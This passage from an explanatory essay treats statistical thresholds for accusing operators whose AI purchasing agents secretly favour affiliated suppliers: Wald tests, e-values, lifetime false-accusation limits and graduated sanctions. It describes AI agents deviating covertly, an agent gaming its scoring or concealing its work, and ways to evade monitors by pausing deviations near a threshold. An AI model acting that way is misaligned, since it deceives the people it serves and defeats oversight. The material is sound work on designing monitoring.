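The evidence-based version means accusing the purchasing agent when the likelihood ratio is above 1. This puts the threshold at 15 whatever the prior, with a false accusation rate of 7.3% and a missed deviation rate of 8.0%. The two rates are close, so on this reading the Supreme Court's claim about equal risks is roughly right.

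If both mistakes are equally bad, the minimax rule also supports a threshold of 15, where the larger of the two error rates is 8.0%, compared with 12.4% at 14 and 12.9% at 16. This is one justification for the preponderance standard that doesn't require knowing how many operators cheat.

The likelihood ratio rule is also arguably fairer, because an honest operator's risk of accusation doesn't depend on how many other agents deviate. Under this rule, the risk is always 7.3%. Under the 50% cutoff, it is 0.46% in a market where 5% of agents deviate and 29.7% where 90% do, even though the operator's own agent behaves identically in both.

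But ignoring the prior means accusing many more honest operators when deviation is rare. If 5% of agents deviate, 60% of accusations will be false, and if only 1% deviate, 89% will be false. Kaplow compares ignoring priors to judging which of two rectangles is larger by looking only at their widths. He also quotes Lord Hoffmann, a British judge, who said in 2001 that it takes better evidence to show that an animal in Regent's Park was a lioness than that it was an Alsatian. A platform with good records from many operators would discard useful information by ignoring the prior.

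The rule doesn't guarantee low error rates, because they also depend on the amount of evidence. With 25 orders, the reviewer accuses at 4 or more, wrongly accusing 24% of honest operators and missing 23% of deviating ones. With 400 orders and the same standard, both rates are below 0.5%.

With 50 orders, the two error rates are 12% and 19%, so they are not always close. A cutoff of 1 minimises their sum, but it makes them equal only when the two distributions mirror each other.

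Lando found the preponderance standard optimal under idealised conditions, including that only efficiency matters, people are risk-neutral and sanctions cost society nothing. Kaplow adds that a rule that doesn't use priors is optimal only if it discourages no honest activity and a mistaken finding does no harm beyond weakening deterrence. A threshold of 15 was best for deterring deviation under the same conditions, which don't hold if honest operators leave the market.

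### Kaplow's objection and the case for accuracy

Kaplow thinks both sides of this dispute are asking the wrong question. His optimal threshold depends on how many harmful acts a lower threshold deters, how many honest acts it discourages, and what each is worth. None of these enters directly into a preponderance rule. The only direct link between his threshold and that rule is that both depend on how likely harmful and honest acts each are to produce evidence at the threshold.

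He compares the problem to medicine. A vaccine may be worth having for someone with less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of catching the disease, while a dangerous experimental treatment may be a bad idea even for a patient with a 90% chance of dying without it. Nobody would require doctors to treat exactly those patients whose probability of illness is above 50%. In the same way, the best threshold for accusations could correspond to almost any posterior probability.

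Kaplow's *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules* (2013) states each rule as the likelihood ratio it requires, which makes the rules easier to compare. Preponderance, read as a 50% posterior, requires a ratio of (1 − π) / π, where π is the prior. This need not equal the ratio at Kaplow's optimum, which depends on deterrence and chilling instead of the prior.

A stricter standard can even increase the number of mistaken findings. Earlier figures put the cost of false accusations to an honest operator at $92 per batch of 100 orders with a threshold of 19, and $40 with a threshold of 20. If many honest operators earn margins between those amounts, raising the threshold will bring them into the market. Suppose the number of honest batches rises from 300 to 1,000 while 20 batches deviate in both cases:

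| Accuse at this count or above | Honest batches | Honest batches accused | Posterior for a count exactly at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 300 | 1.4 | 72% |
| 20 | 1,000 | 2.0 | 63% |

Although the evidence required is stronger, there are more false accusations, and an agent that just meets the threshold is less likely to be deviating. A platform that wanted to be at least 70% sure of every accusation would meet that goal at 19 but not at 20. Kaplow shows that a given posterior probability can correspond to several thresholds or to none.

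The higher threshold may still be better, because each honest operator is less likely to be accused and customers gain 700 honest batches. If the platform compared thresholds by the number of mistaken accusations, it would conclude the opposite.

Defenders of the traditional standards reply that courts exist to find out what happened. Pardo, in *Second-Order Proof Rules*, says the goals of proof rules are to minimise errors and allocate the risk of error fairly. On this view, a court loses its claim to be obeyed if, to deter others, it finds against someone who probably did nothing wrong. Some critics add that maximising welfare is a contested goal and that courts could never obtain the figures Kaplow's method needs.

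The last criticism is weaker than it looks when it comes from someone who uses a 50% posterior. The prior depends on how many people the threshold deters or chills, so predicting the posterior under a new threshold requires nearly all the information that Kaplow's method does. According to Kaplow, his method also needs only the harm done by each violation. The criticism is stronger when it comes from someone who uses the likelihood ratio rule, which needs neither a prior nor any prediction of behaviour.

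The objection about legitimacy is harder to dismiss, but it applies mainly to deciding individual cases. DeKay quotes the legal scholar Laurence Tribe's view that lawmakers should do these calculations, not the people deciding a case. He also cites *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), in which the Supreme Court said the standard of proof must be set in advance. A platform can divide the work in the same way. Its rule-makers weigh deterrence against chilling when they choose a threshold of 20, and the reviewer decides only whether the record is accurate and reaches 20. Operators can read the threshold before they join, which makes it easier to justify than a court's standard, unless the platform is so dominant that they have no real choice.

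### Writing a standard for AI agents

A rule for accusing operators should say which quantity it limits, because three reasonable wordings lead to quite different results:

| Wording of the rule | Accuse at, with 100 orders | Honest accused / deviating missed | Accuse at, with 25 orders | Honest accused / deviating missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior above 50%, assuming that 5% of agents deviate | 19 | 0.46% / 36% | 8 | 0.23% / 89% |
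| Likelihood ratio above 1, against a 20% policy | 15 | 7.3% / 8% | 4 | 24% / 23% |
| At most 5% of honest agents accused per review | 16 | 4.0% / 13% | 6 | 3.3% / 62% |

A rule that specifies a posterior also needs to specify the prior, who may revise that prior, and when, because the threshold depends on the prior.

A reviewer who uses a likelihood ratio rule has to specify the deviating policy. If the reviewer compares the claimed 10% policy with a 12% policy instead of a 20% one, a ratio above 1 requires only 11 affiliated orders, and the reviewer will accuse 42% of honest operators. An accuser who can choose the alternative after seeing the record could make almost any high count look suspicious.

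Applying a limit on the false accusation rate requires knowing only the claimed policy and the number of orders, so an honest operator can check it without trusting anyone's estimate of how common cheating is. However, the limit does not guarantee that deviations are detected. With 25 orders, the third rule stays within the limit but misses 62% of deviating operators. The limit must also be defined per review or per year, since an operator reviewed weekly has 52 chances a year of being falsely accused.

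The safest approach is to put the count itself in the contract and explain it. For the threshold of 20, the clause might read:

The platform will accuse an operator if its agent picks the affiliated supplier in 20 or more of 100 comparable orders drawn at random. An agent that follows its claimed policy of picking that supplier 10% of the time will reach this threshold in about 0.2% of reviews. A count of exactly 20 is about 85 times as probable under a 20% policy as under the claimed 10% policy. If 5% of agents follow the 20% policy and the rest follow the 10% policy, an agent with a count of exactly 20 has an 82% probability of deviating.

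An operator that disagrees can then dispute a specific figure. For example, it might accept the 0.2% but argue that only 1% of agents deviate, which would make the posterior 46%.

### How the law allocates proof when AI causes harm

The European Union has changed its rules on proof partly because software is hard for outsiders to examine. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the older rules still cover earlier products.

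Under Article 10, the claimant must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it. But the court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required, if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if the damage came from an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use. It must also presume causation when the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.

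A further provision applies when technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then has to show only that a defect, a causal link or both are "likely". The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

The directive doesn't attach a probability to "likely", and it leaves the general standard of proof to national law. Kaplow notes that civil law countries, which include most of the EU, define proof by the judge's subjective belief and don't clearly separate civil from criminal standards. Courts in different member states could therefore apply Article 10 to the same evidence and reach different results.

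The directive would rarely help a customer of the purchasing agent anyway, because it compensates individuals for injury, damage to property and loss of data, and defines a defect in terms of safety. A company that overpaid the affiliated supplier has no claim under it. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

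The company would normally have to rely on its contract or the general law of misrepresentation. In the United States, breach of contract usually has to be proved by a preponderance of the evidence, and many states require clear and convincing evidence for fraud. At a 5% prior, 20 affiliated orders would be enough to prove deviation under both standards, using the judges' average probabilities. But a fraud claim also requires proof of what the operator knew, which the order count can't provide.

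A platform could adapt the EU's presumption about undisclosed evidence for its own contracts by assigning a likelihood ratio to an operator's failure to produce logs. Treating missing logs as conclusive would risk repeating Michigan's mistake of finding people guilty because they hadn't replied. Suppose 5% of honest operators and 50% of deviating ones fail to produce their logs, regardless of the number of affiliated orders. A failure then multiplies the odds of deviation by 10, and at a 5% prior, the preponderance threshold drops from 19 affiliated orders to 16.

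## Setting thresholds when evidence accumulates over time

The thresholds in the last section apply to a single review of 100 orders. An agent that fills 100 orders a week goes through 52 such reviews a year. At a threshold of 19 affiliated orders, an honest operator has a 0.46% chance of being falsely accused in each review. The chance of passing all 52 is 0.9954^52, or 79%, so the platform will falsely accuse about 21% of honest operators within a year and about 70% within five years.

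Raising the threshold to 23 would cut the yearly false accusation rate to 0.6%. But the platform would then catch only 26% of deviating agents in each review, so catching one would take nearly four reviews on average, or about 380 orders. The cumulative false accusation rate would also still reach about 3% after five years.

Pooling all the orders into one growing record doesn't help if the platform runs an ordinary significance test after each order. Such a test gives a p-value, the probability that an honest agent would produce a record at least this extreme. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who keeps checking the p-value is certain to reject an honest system eventually. *Who Drifted* (2026) measured this problem in systems that use a language model to grade outputs. On data where nothing had changed,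 a test with a nominal 5% error rate, repeated after every observation, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on another.

### Wald's two boundaries

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that allows a decision after every observation. The reviewer updates the likelihood ratio after each order, multiplying it by 2 or 8/9 as before. If the ratio reaches an upper boundary A, the reviewer accuses. If it falls to a lower boundary B, the reviewer clears the agent. If it stays between the two, the reviewer waits for the next order.

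Any record that ends at the upper boundary is at least A times as probable under the deviating policy as under the claimed one, so the detection rate must be at least A times the false accusation rate. The same reasoning applies at the lower boundary. If the ratio lands exactly on the boundaries, this gives

A = (1 − missed deviation rate) / (false accusation rate)

B = (missed deviation rate) / (1 − false accusation rate).

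For a false accusation rate of 1% and a missed deviation rate of 5%, A is 95 and B is 0.05. The test takes about 94 orders on average if the agent is deviating and 79 if it is honest. A review with a fixed number of orders would need nearly 200 to achieve the same error rates.

The reviewer can also set the boundaries from costs. With the earlier figures, if the agent is deviating, waiting for another order allows 0.2 more units of harm on average. If the agent is honest, the only loss from waiting is the inspection, say 0.01 units.

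Raising A lowers the false accusation rate, which is roughly 1/A, but it takes longer to catch a deviating agent. Each order from such an agent raises the logarithm of the ratio by 0.2 × ln 2 + 0.8 × ln(8/9), or 0.0444, on average, so the wait is about (ln A) / 0.0444 orders. The expected cost is lowest when

A ≈ (prior odds against deviation) × C_F × 0.0444 / (harm per order).

For an honest agent, the logarithm falls by 0.0367 per order on average, and the corresponding formula is

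B ≈ (prior odds against deviation) × (inspection cost per order) / (C_M × 0.0367).

With odds of 19 to 1 against deviation, a C_F of 200 and a C_M of 100, the boundaries are about 844 and 0.05.

Wald's test suits a factory, where the inspector is finished with a batch of goods after passing it. An agent keeps trading after a reviewer clears it and might start deviating later. A platform that monitors agents for as long as they operate can drop the lower boundary, but it then needs to know how many honest agents will ever reach the upper one.

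### Checking after every order

The running likelihood ratio starts at 1. It falls to 0.89 if the first order goes to an ordinary supplier, rises to 1.78 if the second goes to the affiliate, and falls to 1.58 if the third goes to an ordinary supplier. For an honest agent, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the average ratio across honest agents stays at 1 however many orders they fill. A measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 for an honest agent is called an e-value. It works like the money held by a gambler who starts with one unit and bets against the operator's claim at fair odds.

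The gambler can't beat fair odds by choosing when to quit. Ramdas and Wang, in *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), give the corresponding theorem: the average value across honest agents is still at most 1 when the reviewer decides when to stop by looking at the record. Suppose the platform stops the first time an agent's value reaches 1/a. If more than a fraction a of honest agents ever reached 1/a, they alone would bring the average above a × 1/a = 1, which contradicts the theorem. This result is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939. A platform that accuses at 1/a therefore has a lifetime false accusation rate of at most a, and *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) notes that this holds under arbitrary monitoring.

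*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes the limit as "quite tight" in practice. For the purchasing agent, one order can at most double the value, so the true lifetime rate lies between a/2 and a.

The platform can translate the rule into counts of affiliated orders:

| Orders so far | Average for an honest agent | Average for a deviating agent | Accuse at this count if 1/a = 100 | Accuse at this count if 1/a = 1,000 |
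|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 12 |
| 50 | 5 | 10 | 13 | 16 |
| 100 | 10 | 20 | 21 | 24 |
| 200 | 20 | 40 | 35 | 38 |
| 500 | 50 | 100 | 79 | 82 |

An agent that picks the affiliate 20% of the time takes roughly ln(100) / 0.0444 = 104 orders on average to reach 100, and roughly 156 to reach 1,000. These figures ignore overshoot, the amount by which the last order carries the value past the threshold. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) proves an upper limit on the average that includes overshoot, which is 119 orders for the first threshold and 171 for the second. About one deviating agent in ten will take more than 200 orders to reach 100. A threshold of 100 is still much faster than repeated reviews with a threshold of 23, which would take 380 orders, and it keeps the false accusation rate below 1% for the agent's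 whole life.

### Choosing a from the costs

The formula for A also gives the best value of 1/a, because dropping the lower boundary leaves the trade-off at the upper one essentially unchanged. With the same costs and a 5% prior, the expected cost per agent is:

| 1/a | Highest lifetime false accusation rate | Orders to catch a 20% agent | Cost of false accusations | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
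| 20 | 5% | 67 | 9.50 | 0.67 | 10.17 |
| 100 | 1% | 104 | 1.90 | 1.04 | 2.94 |
| 844 | 0.12% | 152 | 0.23 | 1.52 | 1.74 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 156 | 0.19 | 1.56 | 1.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 207 | 0.02 | 2.07 | 2.09 |

The conventional 5% error rate is by far the worst choice in the table. As with a single review, setting the threshold too high is safer than setting it too low, because multiplying the threshold by ten adds only 52 orders to the wait.

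C_F needs to include everything the operator loses over its remaining life. The figure of 200 is for a month's suspension. If the platform excludes operators permanently and an honest operator loses 2,000 units as a result, the best threshold rises to about 8,400 and the wait to about 204 orders.

### Permanent punishment on statistical evidence

The deterrence condition for a single review compares one gain with one sanction. An operator that expects to keep trading compares its total future payoff under the two policies, so the speed of detection matters as much as its probability. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) shows when statistical punishment can keep such operators honest.

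In their model, players meet for endless rounds. They agree on how likely each player is to choose each action, but they see only the actions chosen. Each player follows the agreement and tests whether the others do too. The first time any test rejects, all the players switch permanently to a punishment, a set of strategies from which no one gains by changing strategy alone.

The tests have to meet two conditions:

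- If everyone is honest, the probability that a given player's test ever rejects is at most γ/N, where N is the number of players. The chance that punishment ever starts by mistake is then at most γ.
- If someone deviates by at least a set amount ε, the probability that the deviation is still undetected must fall fast enough over time for the expected detection time to be finite.

The second condition leaves out smaller deviations because they are nearly impossible to detect. They also gain the player little, at most ε on a payoff scale from 0 to 1.

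Cooperation then holds if the players are patient enough. Let the discount factor be the value today of one unit received a round later. The condition is

(discount factor)^(expected detection time) ≥ (best payoff − (1 − γ) × agreed payoff) / (best payoff − punishment payoff).

The left side is small when detection is slow, because punishment then comes late. The right side is large when deviating is tempting or false punishment is likely, since an honest player who expects to be punished anyway has less to lose by deviating. If the condition holds, no player can gain more than ε + γ by deviating, and honest players get at least a fraction 1 − γ of the agreed payoff.

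To apply this to the purchasing agent, treat each order as a round. Let the operator's best payoff be 1 and its payoff after exclusion 0. Using the detection times above:

| Agreed payoff | γ | Orders to detect | Discount factor needed per order | The same over a year with 12 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1% | 104 | 0.985 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 0.1% | 156 | 0.990 | 0.88 |
| 0.3 | 1% | 104 | 0.997 | 0.96 |

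An operator that fills 100 orders a week meets any of these easily. One that fills a single order a month and values next year's income at 85% of this year's will stay honest in the first case but might not in the second. The stricter test makes false punishment less likely, but it delays deserved punishment by more than four years. An operator that makes only a small profit from honest work has to be even more patient.

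These numbers are more favorable than what Capitaine and colleagues can prove, because they are calculated for a reviewer who knows the deviating policy. Their test estimates that policy from the agent's past actions. For a deviation of ten percentage points and a γ of 1%, the first term of their upper limit on detection time is already about 4,600 orders, and the second term contains an unspecified constant. The test itself would need far fewer orders, roughly 150 to catch the 20% agent, compared with 104 when the reviewer knows the deviating policy.

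It would also catch agents that pick affiliated suppliers too rarely. An agent that picked none in its first 87 orders would push the value past 100. That is a deviation from the 10% policy, but few customers would want the platform to punish it. A platform that cares only about favouritism should test only for rates above 10%.

### Testing continuously or in blocks

The guarantee for continuous testing covers only stationary deviations, in which the player picks one wrong policy and sticks to it. Capitaine and colleagues also analyse a batch version that covers every possible deviation. It divides the rounds into blocks of fixed length. At the end of each block, it compares the frequencies of the player's actions in that block with the agreed frequencies, ignoring earlier blocks.

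With blocks of 100 orders and a tolerance of ten percentage points, the batch version is nearly the same as the earlier rule of accusing at 20, except that it would also accuse an agent with no affiliated orders. An honest agent fails about one block in 500. Capitaine and colleagues prove that under the batch version a false punishment eventually happens with probability one. Players still cooperate because they expect it to be far off, but with weekly reviews it would come after about ten years on average, and it is permanent.

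| | Continuous | Batch |
|---|---|---|
| Limits lifetime false punishment | Yes | No |
| Deviations covered | Stationary only | All |
| Following the agreement remains worthwhile after almost any history | Not guaranteed | Yes |

The last row follows from how much of a player's record each test counts. In the continuous test, a long honest record counts in the player's favour and can offset a long period of later deviation. The batch version counts good behaviour only within the current block.

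However, the batch version covers all deviations in the sense that it limits what a player can gain from them. An operator that knows where the blocks begin can still stop at 19 affiliated orders in each one, unless the platform draws the orders at random. In the continuous test, an operator that tracks its value can avoid accusation by pausing its affiliated orders whenever the value gets close to the threshold. But it then needs about six ordinary orders to offset each affiliated one, so affiliated orders can't exceed about 14.5% of its total in the long run. The continuous test limits the average over the agent's life, rather than limiting each block as the batch test does.

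For two players with two actions each, and a guarantee that no one can gain more than 0.1 by deviating, the published formula requires blocks of about 1.1 million rounds, so the theory doesn't give platforms a practical block length.

Liu (2026), in *Blackwell Boundaries*, applies review blocks to an AI agent that may work honestly, exploit flaws in how its work is scored, or conceal what it does. Each task produces one of two audit signals, and the principal restricts the agent's access if a particular signal appears anywhere in a block of n tasks. Deviating doesn't pay if

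gain ≤ (discount factor)^n × (probability of restriction) × (loss from restriction).

Longer blocks make restriction more likely but delay it. For one type of deviation, the probability of restriction after a block of n tasks is 1 − 0.6^n. With a discount factor of 0.9 per task, blocks of three tasks deter deviations with the largest gains, up to 57% of the loss from restriction. The limit is 36% for single-task blocks and 35% for blocks of ten.

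This calculation leaves out honest agents. In Liu's example, an honest agent produces each signal half the time, so the principal restricts it in 1 − 0.5^n of blocks. With three tasks per block, that is 87.5%, compared with 78.4% for the deviating agent. Deviating therefore makes restriction less likely, so the rule does not deter it. (Liu's text names the second signal as the trigger, but the formulas fit the first. If the second is the trigger, the other type of deviation has the lower risk.) The principal would do better to keep a running likelihood ratio for each type of deviation and restrict the agent when the average of the two ratios reaches 100. It would then catch the two types after roughly 260 and 47 tasks, while restricting at most 1% of honest agents over their lifetimes.

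### Vague claims and unknown deviations

The same averaging helps when the reviewer doesn't know how far an agent deviates. If the true rate is 15%, a ratio built for 20% takes about 1,200 orders to reach 100, while one built for 15% takes about 380. Averaging the two adds little delay, because the average is always at least half of the larger ratio. If the true rate is 20%, making up a factor of two takes about 16 more orders.

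Gauthier and colleagues tested this approach in a simulated chase on a grid, where a predator was supposed to move at random but sometimes pursued its prey. The monitor averaged over several possible frequencies of pursuit. Detection time grew with the inverse square of the deviation, so halving a deviation roughly quadruples the time to detect it. The same relationship held in a simulated football game where the monitor knew the size of the deviation. Even a perfectly tuned test takes about 2,200 orders to detect a deviation by a purchasing agent at 12%.

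The method also handles claimed rates that vary with circumstances. An operator might claim that its agent picks the affiliate in 5% of orders for office supplies and 30% of orders for shipping. The reviewer calculates each order's ratio using the probabilities for its category, then multiplies the ratios as before.

With enough data, an overly exact claim becomes a problem for honest operators. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) describes this problem for models learned from data. Such a model is never exactly right, so a monitor that tests it exactly is nearly certain to raise an alarm. The remedy is to test a range of models. An operator could likewise claim that its agent picks the affiliate in at most 12% of orders. The reviewer would then compare 20% with 12%, and the lifetime limit would hold for any rate up to 12%. Detection would be slower, taking about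 178 orders instead of 104.

### When old evidence should expire

If an agent behaves well for years and then starts favouring the affiliate, its running value is far below 1 when the favouring starts. Each honest order lowers the value's logarithm by 0.0367, and each order under the 20% policy raises it by 0.0444, so each honest order delays detection of the later deviation by about 0.83 of an order.

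One solution is to restart the value at 1 whenever it falls below 1, so that past good behaviour can't offset later evidence of deviation. The platform then loses its lifetime limit on false accusations, because an honest agent will eventually reach any threshold. Statisticians instead describe such a monitor by its average run length, which is the average time before a false alarm. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) calls this the monitor's "lifespan" before someone must reset it. A threshold of 1,000 guarantees an average run of at least 1,000 orders, or ten weeks at 100 orders a week, although the actual run may be much longer.

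To keep the lifetime limit, the platform can open a new running value every 100 orders and add them together with weights that sum to 1, such as 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. Zhou and colleagues use weighted restarts like these for audits in which failures emerge late. If the agent deviates only after a period of honesty, the approximate wait until the total reaches 100 is:

| Honest orders before deviating | Orders to catch it with one running value | Orders to catch it with weighted restarts |
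|---|---|---|
| 0 | 104 | 119 |
| 500 | 517 | 188 |
| 5,000 | 4,235 | 281 |

Later restarts have smaller weights, so the delay still grows. *E-detectors* (2022) attributes this to lifetime control, under which the delay typically rises without limit, with the logarithm of the time at which the change occurs. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, restarts improved detection when the test estimated the failure rate as it ran, but made little difference when the reviewer fixed the rate in advance. Those audits were short, however, and the table suggests that restarts matter most for agents with long records.

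An update to the underlying model also calls for a fresh start, because the agent's policy may have changed since the earlier orders. If the platform opened a new account with a threshold of 100 after every monthly update, an honest operator's chance of a false accusation could reach 11% a year. The platform could instead use the same weights to set the threshold at 200 for the first version, 600 for the second and 1,200 for the third, which keeps the lifetime limit at 1%. Catching a 20% agent would take about 160 orders on the third version.

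The old orders help little in deciding whether the current agent is safe to leave running, but they remain evidence that the operator broke its promise before the update. The platform should therefore keep the old account and allow later findings about that period to count against it. Otherwise an operator whose value had reached 90 could escape the accusation by installing an update.

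## Matching the sanction to the strength of the evidence

When an agent's running value is 90 and the accusation threshold is 100, the platform has strong evidence of deviation but can't act on it. With a single threshold, the platform can only accuse the operator or leave the agent alone. Most platforms could also examine the agent's orders more closely or take away some of its permissions. When these options exist, a public accusation needs stronger evidence than it does with a single threshold.

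### Three thresholds from one loss table

Suppose the platform can respond in four ways. The figures are invented, but the first and last rows match the earlier costs of 100 for a missed deviation and 200 for a false accusation.

| Response | Loss if the agent is honest | Loss if it is deviating |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 |
| Inspect more closely | 4 | 60 |
| Restrict permissions | 15 | 25 |
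| Accuse publicly and exclude | 200 | 0 |

Inspection catches some deviations early. A restriction, such as requiring a person to approve each affiliated order, prevents more harm but also slows honest orders.

With q as the posterior, the expected losses are 100q, 4 + 56q, 15 + 10q and 200 − 200q. The platform should pick the lowest. Moving up one step is worthwhile when the posterior odds exceed

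(extra loss if honest) / (loss avoided if deviating).

| Step | Odds needed | Posterior needed | Affiliated orders in 100, at a 5% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to inspection | 4/40 = 0.10 | 9% | 16 |
| Inspection to restriction | 11/35 = 0.31 | 24% | 17 |
| Restriction to accusation | 185/25 = 7.4 | 88% | 21 |

When the platform could only accuse or do nothing, it accused an operator once the posterior probability of deviation reached 67%. Adding restriction as a third response raises that cutoff to 88%. Accusing a deviating operator saves 100 units compared with doing nothing but only 25 compared with a restriction, while an honest operator loses 185 units more from an accusation than from a restriction.

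An intermediate step is worth having only if it does little enough harm to honest operators. If inspection caused an honest operator a loss of more than 8 units instead of 4, the platform would never inspect and would go straight from doing nothing to imposing a restriction at a posterior of 17%.

Among 1,000 agents, of which 50 deviate, the results would be:

| Affiliated orders | Response | Honest agents | Deviating agents |
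|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | Do nothing | 912 | 6 |
| 16 | Inspect | 18 | 3 |
| 17 to 20 | Restrict | 19 | 18 |
| 21 or more | Accuse | 0.8 | 22 |

The expected loss per review falls from 2.68 to 1.80, and the share of honest operators accused falls from 0.20% to 0.08%. But an honest operator's own expected loss rises from 0.40 to 0.54 units per batch, because inspections and restrictions are more common than accusations were. This increase could drive out an operator with a very thin margin.

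Deterrence also weakens slightly, because agents with exactly 20 affiliated orders now face a restriction instead of exclusion. If each response costs a deviating operator as much as it costs an honest one, the four-step rule deters deviations that gain up to 93 units, compared with 108 for a single threshold of 20.

### Certainty, gravity and past findings

The loss table scales the response to the probability that the agent deviated. Platforms can also scale a sanction to how serious the deviation is or to how many times they have already found the operator deviating. These three approaches can lead to different sanctions for the same case, though people often merge them under the name "proportionate sanctions".

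In a review of 100 orders, it is easy to confuse how strong the evidence is with how serious the deviation is, because a higher count suggests both that the agent deviated and that it deviated a lot. A long record can give strong evidence of a small deviation. An agent that picks the affiliated supplier in 11% of 100,000 orders has almost certainly departed from a 10% policy, but the sanction should be small because each customer has lost very little.

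An operator's past findings can justify a lower accusation threshold, but the heavier sanction that often goes with a repeat finding needs stronger evidence. Suppose 30% of operators with an earlier finding deviate again, compared with 5% of the rest. Using 30% as the prior lowers the threshold from 21 affiliated orders to 19. But the platform might also decide that the earlier sanction was too weak and exclude repeat offenders permanently. If permanent exclusion costs an honest operator 2,000 units, the posterior has to exceed 98.8%, which brings the threshold back to 21.

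The best-known support for graduated sanctions comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. She looked beyond the debate between private ownership and state control and studied how communities managed shared resources such as irrigation systems (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*). In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she found that communities whose arrangements lasted tended to start with small penalties and reserve heavier ones for serious or repeated violations.

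Case studies of farmers who share irrigation water support scaling sanctions to the seriousness of the violation and to past findings against the violator. They offer little guidance on how sanctions should vary with certainty, because neighbours who catch a farmer taking water out of turn usually know what he did. They also can't show how much the graduated sanctions contributed by themselves. The farmers had to go on living beside each other, whereas an operator with a bad record might register again under a new name.

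### Acting on suspicion without punishing it

An agent with 17 affiliated orders has a 28% posterior probability of deviating, so a platform that restricts it is probably acting against an honest operator. One objection is that restricting the agent punishes its operator on suspicion. The operator either deviated or didn't, and a 28% chance of guilt doesn't mean the operator deserves 28% of the penalty.

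For fines and other penalties, the objection is sound. At a 5% prior, a fine for exactly 17 affiliated orders would penalize more than two honest operators for each deviating one. It would also be a poor deterrent, because a deviating agent is 7.4 times as likely as an honest one to have exactly 17 such orders, but more than 500 times as likely to have 21 or more. A platform that needs more deterrence should therefore increase the penalty for the highest counts, as far as operators' stakes allow.

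Inspections and restrictions have a different justification. They should gather information or limit harm, and be worth using even if the platform compensated the operator for the inconvenience. In the loss table, inspection is useful only because it reduces the loss caused by a deviating agent from 100 to 60. An inspection that neither revealed nor prevented anything would not be justified at any posterior probability of deviation.

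Restrictions can also be narrow. Leibo and colleagues draw on work by Edella Schlager and Ostrom showing that property rights can be separated, so that someone may use land without being allowed to sell it. Similarly, a platform could require approval before an agent chooses the affiliated supplier and leave its other permissions unchanged.

Low steps also need to stay confidential. If an honest operator loses the same 75 units in contracts and reputation as before because a restriction is made public, the cost of a restriction rises from 15 to 90, and the platform should restrict only above a posterior of 71%. At a 5% prior, that requires 20 affiliated orders, which would also be enough for an accusation, so the platform would never use the restriction.

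### Why partial slashing can make cheating pay

Some blockchain services already soften their sanctions by slashing only part of a stake. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, study whether this still deters cheating when the provider keeps trading. In the services they consider, customers pay a provider to run a particular language model, and the provider might secretly run a cheaper one. The service reruns a random share of queries and slashes the provider's stake if it detects cheating. ("Restaking" means that a deposit already securing a blockchain also backs other services.)

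Let c be the probability that the service audits a query, α the fraction of the stake it slashes after a failed audit, S the stake, and Δ what the provider saves by cheating on one query. The usual one-round condition for honesty is

c × α × S ≥ Δ.

Suppose the provider earns 1 unit per query and saves 0.25 units by cheating. If the service audits 1% of queries and slashes 20% of the stake when it detects cheating, the stake must be at least 125 units for the expected penalty to match the saving (0.01 × 0.2 × 125 = 0.25).

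After one failed audit, the stake is 100 and the expected penalty for cheating again is 0.20. The saving is still 0.25, so cheating is now profitable on every query, and each further slash makes it more profitable. An honest provider that loses 25 units because of a mistaken audit has the same financial reason to cheat.

Shang and colleagues calculate how much larger the initial stake has to be to stop a provider from cheating all the time. Let δ be the discount factor per round. With constant cheating, the expected stake shrinks by a factor of 1 − cα each round. The total discounted saving is Δ / (1 − δ), and the total discounted penalty is cαS / (1 − δ + δcα). The penalty is at least as large as the saving when

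c × α × S ≥ Δ × (1 + δcα / (1 − δ)).

With a discount factor of 0.95, the multiplier in brackets is 1.038, so the required stake rises from 125 to about 130. With a discount factor of 0.98, the multiplier is 1.098, and it grows without limit as providers become more patient. This condition covers only cheating from the start, and a provider whose stake has already fallen below 125 would still gain by cheating.

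Shang and colleagues report that three services pass the one-round test but leave cheating profitable. At a discount factor of 0.95, constant cheating raises a provider's total payoff by 5.4% to 8.2% on EigenAI, 2.6% to 3.9% on VeriLLM and 1.5% to 2.5% on Sertn AVS.

These figures are doubtful. They assume that each provider's stake exactly equals the one-round minimum. Even then, the formula from Shang and colleagues gives a gain of 0.9% with the parameters used above, which are their parameters for a service like EigenAI. Their discount factors may also be too low. They report that 0.5% to 1.5% of operators leave each day, which implies a factor of about 0.985 to 0.995, not the 0.92 to 0.98 they use. With the higher factors, the formula gives gains of 3% to 7%, and the stake multiplier is 1.13 to 1.39.

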